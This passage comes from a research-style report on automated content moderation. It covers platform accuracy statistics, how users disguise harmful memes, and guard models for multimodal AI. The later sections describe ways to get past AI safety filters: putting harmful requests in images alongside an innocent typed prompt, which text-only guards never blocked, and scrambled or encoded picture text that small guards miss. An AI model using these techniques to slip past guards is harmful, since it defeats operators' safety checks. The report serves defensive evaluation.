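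Prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of violation, though it should have risen if Meta were missing much more. For nudity and sexual activity on Facebook, it fell from 0.10–0.11% of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits large language models with closing gaps in enforcement. This drop is the best public evidence that the new systems work, but it concerns nudity, not memes.

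Part of the fall could be due to a change in measurement. In March 2026, Meta wrote that its next reports would reflect its use of AI tools to measure prevalence. Measurement had affected the numbers before. At the end of 2025, nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from at most 0.07% of views to at least 0.09%, and Meta attributed this to better training for the people who label the samples.

Quarterly averages can also hide short breakdowns. A bug in late 2025 more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for what Meta called a very brief period. Meta also acknowledges that its precision figure covers most, but not all, of its enforcement actions. The company sorts its results by policy area, such as nudity or terrorism, so a hateful sentence typed in a post and the same sentence in a screenshot count toward the same total.

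### What platforms report to the EU

The DSA requires platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is, and since early 2026 they have had to use a common format. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected eight large platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. The first three columns of numbers below are the platforms' own. The last column, calculated from them, estimates how much of the content in each platform's measurement broke the rules.

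| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | Roughly 3% to 10% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
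| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |

In TikTok's row, for example, a recall of 93.8% means that the software catches 938 of 1,000 violating items and misses 62. A precision of 97.6% means that it also wrongly flags about 23 harmless items, which brings the total to about 85 mistakes. An accuracy of 91.8% means that 8.2% of all decisions are mistakes, so 85 mistakes imply about 1,037 decisions, 1,000 of them on violating items.

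TikTok seems to have measured its software on a sample in which almost everything broke the rules, perhaps content that the software or a user had already flagged. Recall on such a sample can be high even if the software misses many violations elsewhere. Facebook and Instagram report much lower recall, but they seem to have used something closer to ordinary posts, where violations are rare. The differences in recall may therefore mostly reflect how the platforms chose their samples.

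Snapchat's precision, recall and accuracy cannot all come from the same set of decisions, because that precision and recall would put accuracy at about 90% or higher, above the figure Snapchat reported. Snapchat reported by country, so the numbers may be averages across countries. YouTube's recall would mean its software catches 15 of every 10,000 violating items, which is so low that YouTube probably counts in an unusual way.

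Facebook's 52% figure is one of the few public estimates of what a platform's software misses. People may catch some of the posts the software misses, so the figure isn't the share of violating posts that stays up. The 100% accuracy reported with it means little because the set contained so few violations.

Even a low error rate produces many mistakes when a platform removes millions of posts. Social Media Today reports that TikTok found that 97.6% of its automated decisions in late 2025 were correct, and that it removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. If the error rate stayed the same, more than two million of those automated removals were mistakes.

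None of these figures separates out posts with text in images. The EU's format includes an overall figure and one for each of the EU's 24 official languages, and only Facebook and Instagram supplied all 24. Even Pinterest, where most posts are images, doesn't distinguish pictures with writing from those without.

### From 94% precision to 0.3%

Facebook's combination of high precision and low recall may be partly deliberate, because a platform has to set a high threshold when harmful posts are rare. The relationship between a filter's error rates and its precision is:

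precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are harmful. A filter might flag 85% of hateful memes (its recall) and 5% of harmless ones (its false positive rate). These figures are illustrative and do not describe any platform, but they would be good results for a meme detector. On a research test set in which half the memes are hateful, the filter would correctly flag 42.5% of all the memes and wrongly flag 2.5%, so its precision would be 0.425 / (0.425 + 0.025), or about 94%.

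If instead 2 posts in 10,000 are harmful, a million posts contain 200 harmful ones. The same filter catches 170 of them, but it also flags 5% of the 999,800 harmless posts, which is 49,990. Its precision is 170 out of 50,160, or about 0.3%. A platform that removed everything the filter flagged would delete almost 300 harmless posts for each harmful one.

To reach 90% precision with the same recall, the filter could flag only about 19 harmless posts in a million. Operators can get closer to that rate by raising the threshold, but recall then falls, because many harmful memes get middling scores. Memes like the Polish curtain are probably among them, since neither the words nor the picture is alarming on its own.

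Staged review catches some of the harmful posts that a high threshold would miss. A fast filter flags many posts, a slower model checks them, and people decide the cases that remain. Suppose, again for illustration, that the slower model confirms 90% of the harmful posts it receives and 1% of the harmless ones, and that reviewers then confirm 90% of the harmful posts they receive and 2% of the harmless ones.

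| | Harmful posts | Harmless posts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the fast filter | 170 | 49,990 | 0.3% |
| Confirmed by the slower model | 153 | 500 | 23% |
| Confirmed by reviewers | 138 | 10 | 93% |

Reviewers see about 650 posts per million instead of 50,000, and precision is back above 90%. The whole process catches 138 of the 200 harmful posts, or 69%, because each stage misses some of them.

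Real stages are unlikely to do this well. The harmless posts that a fast filter wrongly flags, such as memes that quote a slur to criticise it, are also the ones the next model is most likely to get wrong. The assumption about reviewers is also generous for memes. Trained people disagreed with the official label on about 15% of the Hateful Memes test set. If reviewers had the same error rate on both harmful and harmless posts here, they would correctly confirm 130 harmful posts and wrongly confirm 75 harmless ones, and precision would be only 63%.

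A platform can also remove posts with very high scores automatically and send uncertain ones to human reviewers. Under Instagram's breast cancer fix, for example, the software sends a nude picture to a reviewer if it detects text about the disease. This approach depends on having enough reviewers. When there are too few, the ranking software determines which posts go unreviewed, as it did with ten of the reports about the curtain.

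### 13% fewer mistakes?

Meta argues that its newer AI systems make better decisions than the reviewers they are replacing. In a statement that Harrison Dupré reproduces in full, the company said that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing against violating content, and found 10% more actual violations.

Meta gave this statement to the Guardian, which had interviewed several unnamed employees for an article published on November 25, 2026. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the article's account of "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026), the employees said that the AI systems handle nuance poorly, especially outside English, and often remove posts that should stay up. One said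 that the software can make mistakes on a greater scale because it works faster than people. Months earlier, an insider had told the Financial Times that the models still removed or hid harmless content and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout, according to The Decoder's summary of the report.

Both sides could be right. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes, 90 in widely used languages and 10 in smaller ones. A system that makes 20% fewer mistakes in the widely used languages and 50% more in the smaller ones would make 72 and 15, or 87 in total. Mistakes would fall by 13% overall, but moderation would get seriously worse for people who post in the smaller languages.

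The employee's point about scale also fits Meta's figure. If the new system makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision but acts on over 15% more posts than people did, the total number of mistakes goes up. A 13% improvement is still modest, since it would raise a precision of 90% to only 91.3%.

Reports of wrongful account bans are more vivid but weaker evidence. Constantin (2026) retells several from the New York Times in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business in Portugal with nearly a million followers. Meta flagged their accounts for deletion over alleged fraud and rejected their appeal a week later. Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organisation in New York, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain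 its bans and let a person review appeals.

A Meta spokesman said the company's older tools had banned all five accounts the Times asked about. If so, the cases aren't evidence against the new system, though they show what happens to people when an appeal fails. They also concern fraud and hacking more than text in images.

Outsiders can rarely check whether a platform was right to suspend an account. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes over suspended accounts but could decide fewer than 150 on their merits, because the platforms usually did not supply the post that had led to the suspension. It overturned the suspension in about a third of the cases it could review.

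### The data that would settle it

Meta's statement doesn't define "mistake", which could mean a wrongful removal, a missed violation or both. It gives no underlying error rates or results by language. It also doesn't specify who decided the correct answers. If the same experienced reviewers whose past rulings trained the model decided them, the model would have an advantage over ordinary reviewers, even on questions where the experienced reviewers are wrong.

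A fair test would give the same posts to the AI system and to ordinary reviewers, with neither seeing the other's decision. Outside experts who speak the language would then judge each post without knowing who had decided what. Meta would publish figures for wrongful removals and missed violations for each language and policy, with text-in-image content listed separately.

The test would need to be large. If people are wrong in 10% of removals and the AI system in 8.7%, which is 13% fewer, a comparison of separate samples needs about 8,000 removals from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Collecting that many is easy for English but harder for a language with few users. Measuring missed violations is harder still. With 2 harmful posts in 10,000, a random sample of 8,000 posts would contain one or two, so testers have to oversample risky posts and correct for this afterwards.

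Facebook and Instagram already give the EU accuracy figures for each of its official languages. Comparing the figures for late 2025 and late 2026 would show whether accuracy has fallen in the smaller languages, as long as Meta measures it the same way. If Meta published separate appeal success rates for decisions by the old and new systems, those would help too.

In its breast cancer decision, the Oversight Board asked for something similar, an internal audit that would continuously check a representative sample of automated removals. In May 2025, the Board wrote that Meta still had not addressed the recommendation.

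## How do users change their posts to avoid detection, and what has worked against it?

Some users change a post after a filter removes it. An audit of past removals can find mistakes in how the filter handled earlier posts, but it can't be used to predict these changes, which defeat different steps of the process. Users can get past a search of typed text by moving the words into a picture, and past OCR by making those words hard to read. Altering a picture that the platform has already judged can stop it from matching the copy in the platform's matching bank. Users can also get past the final judgement with codes and in-jokes, because software may read every word correctly and still miss what the post means to insiders.

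### Words that people can read and software can't

Spammers moved their advertisements into pictures in the mid-2000s to get past text filters. Similar posts on social media are harder to count because people also share screenshots for innocent reasons. For *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) collected 5,000 images from Twitter, Instagram, Weibo and the Chinese forum Baidu Tieba. Three annotators reviewed each image, and 240 (4.8%) were classified as both toxic and deliberately altered to get past moderation.

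That is good evidence that real users do this, but it doesn't reliably show how common it is. The paper's abstract describes all 5,000 images as toxic, but according to its method section, the annotators had to decide whether they were. The annotators also had to guess at users' motives, and someone who covers part of a screenshot may only be hiding a friend's name.

The researchers sorted the changes into 21 kinds. About three-quarters of the changes they recorded affected the finished picture, rather than the spelling, lettering or layout of the words. They then made test images with the same kinds of change and ran them through five commercial moderation services and one research model. In the worst case, every altered image got through. The tests show what such changes could do to the software of 2023, but they don't measure how often users succeeded.

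### Altering a picture the platform already knows

There is much less evidence that users deliberately alter pictures to get them past a matching bank. Altered copies are common, and strict hash matching missed many of them in Paudel and colleagues' tests. But people often crop memes, add captions and save files at lower quality for other reasons, and an altered file doesn't show why someone altered it. Users also can't see what is in a bank, so they may not know that a match got their last post removed.

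A platform could investigate this better than outsiders can. It could count how often an account uploads a changed copy soon after the bank has blocked the original.

### Codes

"Algospeak" means words that people respell or replace to avoid moderation. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) describes it as a practice that communities develop themselves and that relies on shared context. This limits how much users can disguise a word, since a heavily disguised one may get past the filter but be impossible for most readers to understand. The paper proposes a metric for the point at which readers can no longer understand the disguised language.

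*When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) provides one of the few counts of coded language in posts. The researchers collected 1,755 potentially harmful videos from feeds recommended to teenagers on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and Kwai, another video app. They identified 13 types of coded language and found coded terms in at least 11.05% of the videos, or about 194. The true share is probably higher, because annotators can count only the codes they recognise. The figure includes codes in titles and speech transcripts as well as on-screen text, so it doesn't show how often they appeared in the image itself.

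Users can also use pictures as code. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) reports that people who promote eating disorders use pictures of certain animals to romanticise frailty, sometimes with an everyday word that insiders take as a request to post their height and weight. OCR could read any word in such a post correctly, and a classifier could identify the animal, without either detecting anything wrong.

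These codes also change quickly. Korean pop imagery was less commonly associated with this kind of content before the early 2020s, so a detector trained on older posts would have had few examples of it. A detector trained on newer posts can wrongly flag harmless ones, because most people who post pictures of Korean pop stars are just fans.

Some people disguise words in harmless posts. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) describes users who respell words such as "lesbian" because they worry that TikTok will remove or suppress their videos. Others disguise words so that only certain viewers will understand them. A filter that treated every disguised word as a warning sign would penalise people who respell words only because they fear being filtered.

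### Nine changes to three meme detectors

In *HateProof*, Aggarwal, Mathew and colleagues (2023) altered memes to measure how much a given change lowers a detector's accuracy. Counts of real posts can't show this, because nobody knows how the detector would have scored the unaltered post. The team chose nine simple changes that a person with little technical knowledge could make: three to the text, five to the whole picture, and one that combined the two.

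The researchers applied the changes to test memes from Hateful Memes, HarMeme and MAMI, then extracted the captions with Google's OCR so that reading errors would reach the detectors as they would on a platform. Two of the three detectors, VisualBERT and UNITER, were joint transformers, and the third combined features from separate text and image models.

The abstract reports drops in macro-F1 of up to 10%, which is roughly UNITER's average loss on HarMeme across all nine changes. The detailed results include larger drops, such as the 28% that VisualBERT lost on HarMeme under the most damaging change. On Hateful Memes, the average losses were only 0.8% to 2.2%, perhaps because the detectors' scores were already low, with macro-F1 between 61 and 64 on unaltered memes.

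Aggarwal and colleagues then tried two defences on UNITER. Contrastive training pairs each training meme with an altered copy and teaches the model to represent the two with similar numbers, and other memes with different ones. A blurred skunk meme, for example, should get similar numbers to the sharp one. Adversarial training adds small disturbances to the model's internal numbers during training, so that it learns to give the same answer despite them. The researchers also averaged the predictions of the two resulting models. The table shows the average loss of macro-F1 over the nine changes, in percent, compared with the original detector on unaltered memes.

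| Dataset | No defence | Contrastive training | Adversarial training | Both, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| HarMeme | 9.9 | 11.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| MAMI | 3.0 | 10.8 | 6.2 | 5.3 |

Contrastive training recovered part of the performance lost to some changes, but on average it made performance slightly worse on two datasets and much worse on MAMI. Together, the defences recovered all of the small loss on Hateful Memes but less than a tenth of the large loss on HarMeme. The researchers suggest that the defences failed on MAMI because its original pictures were of poor quality. With adversarial training, performance fell once the researchers used more than five disturbed versions of each training example.

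All of this concerns detectors that are now several years old. The method is still useful, though, because it tests reading and judging together.

### Captions and pictures altered separately

Tong, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Noise*, ran a similar test on memes about Pride from PrideMM. They altered the captions with typing errors, character changes chosen to mislead a model, short added phrases, and translation into another language and back. They altered the pictures with a fixed pattern of noise, common damage such as blur, and random mixtures of simple edits. Pairing each of the four caption changes with each of the three picture changes gives 12 combinations.

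Researchers made these changes for experiments, and some were unlike anything a user would post. The character changes garbled one sample caption so badly that people would struggle to read it, leaving a user little reason to post it.

The two main detectors were MemeCLIP, built on CLIP, and MemeBLIP2, built on BLIP-2, another model that processes pictures and text. Tong and colleagues also added a module to MemeBLIP2 to clean up its internal representation of the caption. For each caption, the module computes a correction and a gate *g* between 0 and 1:

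new representation = old representation + *s* × *g* × correction

Training sets the scale *s* and determines when the gate *g* opens. For a clear caption, *g* can stay near 0, which leaves the representation almost unchanged. None of the training memes had been altered, so the module was never trained on the damage it was supposed to repair.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The averages are calculated from the results for the 12 combinations.

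| Detector | Unaltered memes | Average of 12 combinations | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemeCLIP | 74.4 | 71.3 | 66.4 |
| MemeBLIP2 | 75.7 | 72.0 | 68.0 |
| MemeBLIP2 with the module | 73.0 | 70.9 | 68.8 |

On altered memes, the detector was slightly less accurate with the module than without it, and it did better in only 3 of the 12 combinations. Tong and colleagues call the version with the module the most robust because altering the memes reduced its accuracy by 2.8% on average, compared with 4.9% without it, but the drop was smaller partly because its accuracy on unaltered memes was already lower. With the module, the detector would classify about 8 more of the 1,003 test memes correctly in the worst case, but 27 fewer when the memes were unaltered.

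The same change also affected the detectors differently. Translating captions into another language and back had no effect on MemeCLIP when used alone, but contributed to its worst result when the picture was damaged too. Used alone, it hurt MemeBLIP2 more than any other caption change, yet it was the least harmful of them when combined with picture damage. Some of this may be chance. MemeBLIP2 scored 75.7% on unaltered memes in one experiment and 76.8% in another, so differences of about a point mean little.

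In *HateProof*, Aggarwal and colleagues found that damaging the picture hurt detectors most, while Tong and colleagues found captions more vulnerable. The results probably differ because a damaged picture in *HateProof* could also spoil the caption that OCR extracted from it. Tong and colleagues altered the picture and caption separately, so a detector given a damaged picture still received a clean transcript of the caption.

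This probably also helped GPT-4.1, which they included for comparison. Its accuracy was 73.8% on unaltered memes and between 72.0% and 74.8% when they altered only the caption or only the picture. In each case, it still had an undamaged copy of the words in either the transcript or the picture. They didn't report results for GPT-4.1 with both altered, which is closer to what happens when someone uploads a distorted meme to a platform.

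### Preparing a filter for altered posts

Training on altered copies can work very well if the copies resemble what users will send. Wang, Huang and colleagues retrained the research model on images with their 21 kinds of change, and its failure rate on such images fell from 100% to 6% with no loss of accuracy on the original test set. Aggarwal and colleagues avoided training on the exact changes they tested, and recovered far less performance. The 6% figure applies to known changes, and real users can choose changes the developers haven't thought of. Keeping the failure rate that low would mean repeatedly collecting new examples and retraining.

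Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, try to avoid this dependence on known changes, although only for typed text. Their system uses a language model to reword each post several times, runs several detectors on all the versions and takes a weighted average of the scores. The rewording is meant to remove changes made to fool a detector. With five rewordings, the original and three detectors, the system produces 18 scores per post, and the rewording takes further computation, so a platform would probably reserve it for doubtful cases. It also seems unlikely to help much with codes, because if the language model can't interpret a coded word, its rewordings will keep only the innocent meaning.

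Another approach is to retrieve similar cases that people have already judged, as Mei and colleagues did with their vote among labelled memes. But the search may find nothing useful when users put an old idea on a new picture. The system in *Fall into a Pit, Gain in a Wit* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares how memes work as well as what they look like. It describes each stored meme on four levels: the broad subject, the target, the technique, and how the meme carries out that technique. It also stores warnings about why a model might misjudge the meme, either by missing the harm or by seeing harm that isn't there. For a new meme, it retrieves the warnings attached to similar ones and adds them to the prompt.

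In one example, two hateful memes made the same derogatory joke with different words and pictures. An ordinary comparison gave them a similarity of 0.55, while the four-level comparison gave 0.95. On 6,626 memes, the system improved F1 by 8.3% on average, and it reportedly remained effective on altered pictures. It still depends on a model to describe the memes. If the model misses a coded meaning, it will describe the post as harmless and the system will retrieve the wrong warnings.

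Lists of known codes cost little and are easy to update, and they are probably the fastest response to a new term. But every ban gives users a reason to invent another code, a cycle that *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* calls self-compounding. Many people may also use a listed word innocently, so a match is safer as a reason to review a post than as a reason to remove it. Somebody also has to delete entries when the codes fall out of use.

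Regular internal testing can show which of these defences needs work. Wang, Huang and colleagues used a method that needs few new labels. Testers take a post that the filter should catch, change its appearance but not its meaning, and check whether the result stays the same. If it changes, they have found an error without anyone having to label the altered post. The test should also include harmless posts, since a filter could otherwise pass by flagging everything that looks odd. Like retraining, this method covers only the changes that testers think of.

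### Ads that only point somewhere else

Successful removals can push offenders to change tactics. Meta's July statement, *Our Work to Fight Child Exploitation on Our Apps* (2026), argues that removing millions of accounts has made it harder to share child abuse material on its platforms, so offenders increasingly post links to material elsewhere. The post may contain nothing illegal. Meta gives no figures for this shift, but it reports removing 160,000 accounts in India in six months using tools that combine suspicious links with other signals. It also shares such signals with other companies through a programme called Lantern.

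In October 2026, Meta introduced a large language model to detect advertisements that use this tactic. It targets what Meta calls "seemingly benign ad content" that the company strongly suspects of covertly directing people to illegal content or harmful activity (MediaPost, *Meta*, 2026). According to a Ukrainian news report, Meta now checks where an ad leads as well as what it contains (Сизов, *Meta запустила ШІ інструменти для виявлення прихованих матеріалів про сексуальне насильство*, 2026). Meta can then block the linked site and act against the accounts behind the ad.

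Checking the website an ad links to is a sensible answer to coded content, because the software no longer has to rely only on a harmless-looking picture and caption. The check needs repeating, since the website can change after Meta approves the ad. The reported announcement doesn't include how many of these ads the model catches or how many honest advertisers it flags. Meta reported acting on 33.2 million pieces of child exploitation content in the first half of 2026, but that total doesn't separate out these ads.

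Meta also announced an AI agent that searches the company's defences for weaknesses before offenders find them. *Meta Deploys AI to Catch Facebook Ads Linked to Child Exploitation* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes this as testing for evasion tactics. An automated tester can try far more variations than a human team and may find some that nobody would have put on a list.

A month before the announcement, *Meta Ran Hundreds of Paid Ads with Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* (2026), an investigation by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, found more than 300 illegal ads that had run on Facebook and Instagram that year. Meta had responded to an earlier batch of 53 by pointing to recently improved detection, but the investigators then found hundreds more, according to *TTP Report* from the group's parent organisation, Campaign for Accountability. Most of these ads showed the abuse openly, which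 is evidence that Meta's ad review missed illegal pictures with little or no disguise. A model for harmless-looking ads doesn't address that failure. Meta says it is adding further AI scans for material its earlier systems missed.

### Does either side have the advantage?

None of these studies follows users and filters over several years, so any answer is partly an inference. Platforms will probably get better at catching posts that make words hard to read. Users have to keep the words legible to other people, and as models get closer to human reading, fewer changes will get past the software without also making the words unreadable to people. GPT-4.1's steady scores fit this, but they are weak evidence because the model always had a clean copy of the words.

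The improvement also helps only with posts that a good model reads. A platform that uses free OCR software, like the programs Breiteneder and colleagues tested, as a first check could still miss a distorted caption long after better models have learned to read it.

Codes are likely to last longer, because reading a coded word correctly doesn't reveal what it means. But users have to teach codes to one another. A small group can keep a code to itself for some time, but an advertiser needs strangers to understand it, and some of them may work for the platform or report the ad. Other people's behaviour can also give a code away. If an innocent-looking animal picture attracts dozens of comments listing heights and weights, a moderator can work out what the post is for without having seen the code before.

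## Do filters on what users send to AI models repeat the platforms' mistakes?

A picture sent to an AI model may go through up to three checks. Developers usually train the model to refuse harmful requests. Many operators also add a guard model, which judges the picture and the typed request before the main model answers. Some run OCR on the picture and pass the extracted words to an ordinary text filter, much as Fumera and colleagues proposed for spam in 2006.

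OpenAI used OCR in this way when it first let people send pictures to GPT-4. Its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes extracting the text from uploaded pictures and scoring it for policy violations, as well as scoring the typed prompt.

Model training has changed since then. Developers used to train models to either help or refuse, depending on the request. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a switch to "safe-completions", which train the model to make its answer safe rather than to classify the user's intent. A model might explain in general terms how a dangerous chemical works but leave out details that would help someone make it. This suits requests whose purpose is unclear, but it makes counting refusals a less reliable measure of safety, since a safe answer may not be a refusal.

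Guard models differ in the inputs they accept. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Content Safety* describes a guard that takes a prompt, one optional image and the main model's response. Google's ShieldGemma 2 classifies images, and the *ShieldGemma model card* gives test results for sexual content, dangerous content and violence, but not for hate speech. The guard in OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* classifies text, so an operator has to convert a meme to text before the guard can check it.

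Developers don't always get a full set of these checks by default. Google Cloud's *Safety overview* lists two default protections for people who build on Gemini: the model's safety training, and a separate layer for child sexual abuse material and copyrighted content. It warns that motivated attackers may still succeed. Unless the developer adds a filter, protection against a hateful meme would depend mainly on Gemini's training.

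### What guard models learn from

Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision (2024) is a vision-language model fine-tuned on examples labelled safe or unsafe. It outputs one of these labels and, for unsafe content, the category of rule broken. *ProGuard* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first guard model designed for pictures and text together. Several later guard models also output an explanation for the label.

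In *OMNIGUARD*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) collected more than 210,000 labelled examples of text, pictures, video and audio. They gave each example and its correct label to a larger model, which wrote an explanation. They then fine-tuned two small models to return a verdict, a category and an explanation. Because the larger models were given the correct labels, their explanations teach the small models how to justify a verdict, which may not help them reach the right one.

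GuardReasoner-Omni comes from a different team, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardReasoner-Omni*. They also started with explanations by larger models, for 181,000 examples, but added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the guard tries several answers and training favours those with higher scores. They used only examples that the guard sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. An answer earns half a point for judging the user's request correctly and half a point for judging the main model's response correctly. If both are correct but the answer is longer than a target length *T*, it loses some of the point:

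score = 1 − *β* × tanh((length − *T*) / *T*)

With a target of 200 tokens and a *β* of 0.2 (illustrative values), a correct answer of 300 tokens scores 0.91. Wrong answers get no length penalty, so training doesn't push the guard to shorten its reasoning on examples it still gets wrong.

*SingGuard* (2026), by a team at the Chinese company Ant Group, describes a guard that receives its rules at the time of use. It can check them one by one, mark each as broken, not broken or not applicable, and return a verdict that names the broken rule. The training data, about 2.5 million text examples and 600,000 with pictures, included the same content under different rules, so that the correct verdict changed with the wording of the rules. In tests with changed rules, SingGuard was right 74% of the time, compared with 65% for Qwen3-VL 8B, a general model.

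Reasoning through every rule is slow, so SingGuard has a mode that stops early when its confidence in the first answer is high enough. It calculates this confidence from the probabilities of the words "safe" and "unsafe". If "safe" has a probability of 0.72 and "unsafe" 0.08, its confidence is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08), or 90%. With a threshold of 95%, it would go on to check the rules. This staged review has the same weakness as Meta's ranking software, which closed most of the reports about the Polish curtain without human review. SingGuard may skip the slower check when a picture and its caption both look harmless, because its confidence in "safe" is already above the threshold.

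### The same request, typed and in a picture

In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a guard covers only typed text. They sent 100 harmful requests in two versions, one typed and one written in a picture. The typed message sent with each picture was "Answer the question shown in the image." They didn't disguise the words in either version.

| Guard | Typed requests blocked | Requests in pictures blocked |
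|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (text only) | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (text only) | 81 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B (text and pictures) | 99 of 100 | 99 of 100 |

The two text-only guards never received the pictures. They received only one innocent sentence, which a student might type under a photograph of a worksheet, so they could only block all such requests or none. They also blocked none of 200 harmless requests sent the same way.

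Spammers used this gap in the mid-2000s, and an operator can close it by choosing a guard that accepts images. OCR would probably have worked too, since the lettering was plain and WildGuard blocked every request when it received the words as text. OCR would be less reliable on real memes, as Breiteneder and colleagues' tests showed.

The harm from this gap depends on the model behind the guard. Without any guard, Qwen3-VL 8B gave harmful answers to only 6 of the 100 requests in pictures, so an ineffective guard made little difference. Pixtral 12B gave harmful answers to 60. With the two text-only guards, that number was 59 and 61, while the guard that accepts pictures reduced it to 2.

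### Do models refuse less often when the words are in a picture?

Older models seem to have repeated the platforms' mistakes. Saha and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Gong and colleagues that putting a harmful request entirely in the picture bypassed a model's safety training more effectively.

The difference may be smaller in newer models, but few public tests measure it directly. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-VL 8B gave harmful answers to 3 of the 100 typed requests and 6 of the 100 in pictures, a difference that could easily be chance. InternVL3 8B, another open model, refused 91 of the 100 requests in pictures without a guard. Pixtral's 60 harmful answers show that some models still answer many such requests, but there is no figure for the same requests typed, so we can't tell whether putting them in pictures made a difference.

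OpenAI's current set of tests with disallowed requests that combine text and pictures dates from 2025. Wizwand's *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, a leaderboard page, gives these percentages of safe responses:

| Model | Hate | Extremism | Illicit content | Attack planning | Self-harm | Erotic content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 96.4 | 94.6 | 95.6 | 98.0 | 99.5 |
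| o3 | 93.5 | 96.2 | 97.2 | 98.0 | 98.2 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 96.8 | 98.0 | 98.8 | 100 | 99.6 | 99.4 |

In April 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 was generally on par with earlier models. OpenAI had dropped the picture tests for illicit content and attack planning because its other tests of disallowed content covered those harms. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, though it scored lower on hate, by an amount that was not statistically significant. OpenAI runs its safety tests without the filters used in deployment, so the scores measure the model's own behaviour.

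High scores in these tests are reassuring, but they don't show whether the filters repeat the platforms' mistakes. The results are sorted by type of harm, not by whether the harmful words were typed or in the picture. A response also counts as safe if it breaks no policy, so a model that misread the writing and gave a harmless answer would pass. A direct test would send each request once as typed text and once as text in a picture, and check that the model had read the picture correctly. It would also need harmless versions of any hateful memes, because a model could otherwise pass by refusing to discuss memes.

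### When the guard reads less than the model

A guard that accepts pictures may still fail to read one that the main model can read. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as guards, using about 184,000 items from 37 existing benchmarks. Some of the models were dedicated guards, and others were general models prompted to judge safety.

One of the benchmarks puts a harmful request in a picture beside an innocent typed instruction. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 99% of these requests, GuardReasoner-Omni 7B caught 95%, OmniGuard 7B caught 77%, and Phi-4-Multimodal, a small general model, caught none. OmniGuard caught 94% and 98% on two benchmarks of typed requests. Those requests were different, so the comparison is rough, but OmniGuard probably does catch fewer harmful requests when the words are in a picture.

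The filters differed more when the words in the picture had been scrambled or encoded. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 93%, GuardReasoner-Omni 7B 67% and OmniGuard 7B 9%. Gemini also flagged every message in a set of encoded typed messages, while both versions of OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni flagged none. Gemini may have decoded the messages or simply treated encoded text as suspicious, and either could be reasonable for a filter.

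Operators want guards to be cheap and fast, so they often choose one much smaller than the model it protects. If the larger model can decode a message that the guard can't, the guard passes the message as meaningless text. Platforms have a similar problem when people can read a distorted caption that OCR can't. Unlike a platform's human readers, though, the main model is software that the operator can inspect and test. The operator could build the guard from the same model family, give both models the picture at the same resolution, and have both transcribe a sample of uploads. The operator can't rely on the guard wherever the main model reads words that the guard misses.

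### "I want to fly"

Zhu, Wen and colleagues introduce OmniGuard with an example much like the skunk meme. The sentence "I want to fly" is harmless, and so is a photograph of a person standing on a rooftop, but together they may express suicidal intent.

OmniGuard did badly on this kind of case. One of the benchmarks Wang and colleagues used, SIUO, pairs safe text with a safe picture so that the two are unsafe together. The 15 guards caught 39% of these pairs on average, while the 7-billion-parameter version of OmniGuard caught 8% and the smaller version 5%. Evidently, describing a problem in a paper or including some examples of it in the training data doesn't ensure that a guard can handle it.

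An overall score can hide such a weakness. Wang and colleagues rank guards by the geometric mean of three scores, for catching harmful requests, passing ordinary ones and avoiding certain false alarms. OmniGuard 7B scored only 67 for catching harmful requests, but it still came third of the 15 with 86.0 because it scored about 97 on each of the other two. The ranking would have been a poor guide for an operator worried about harmful combinations.

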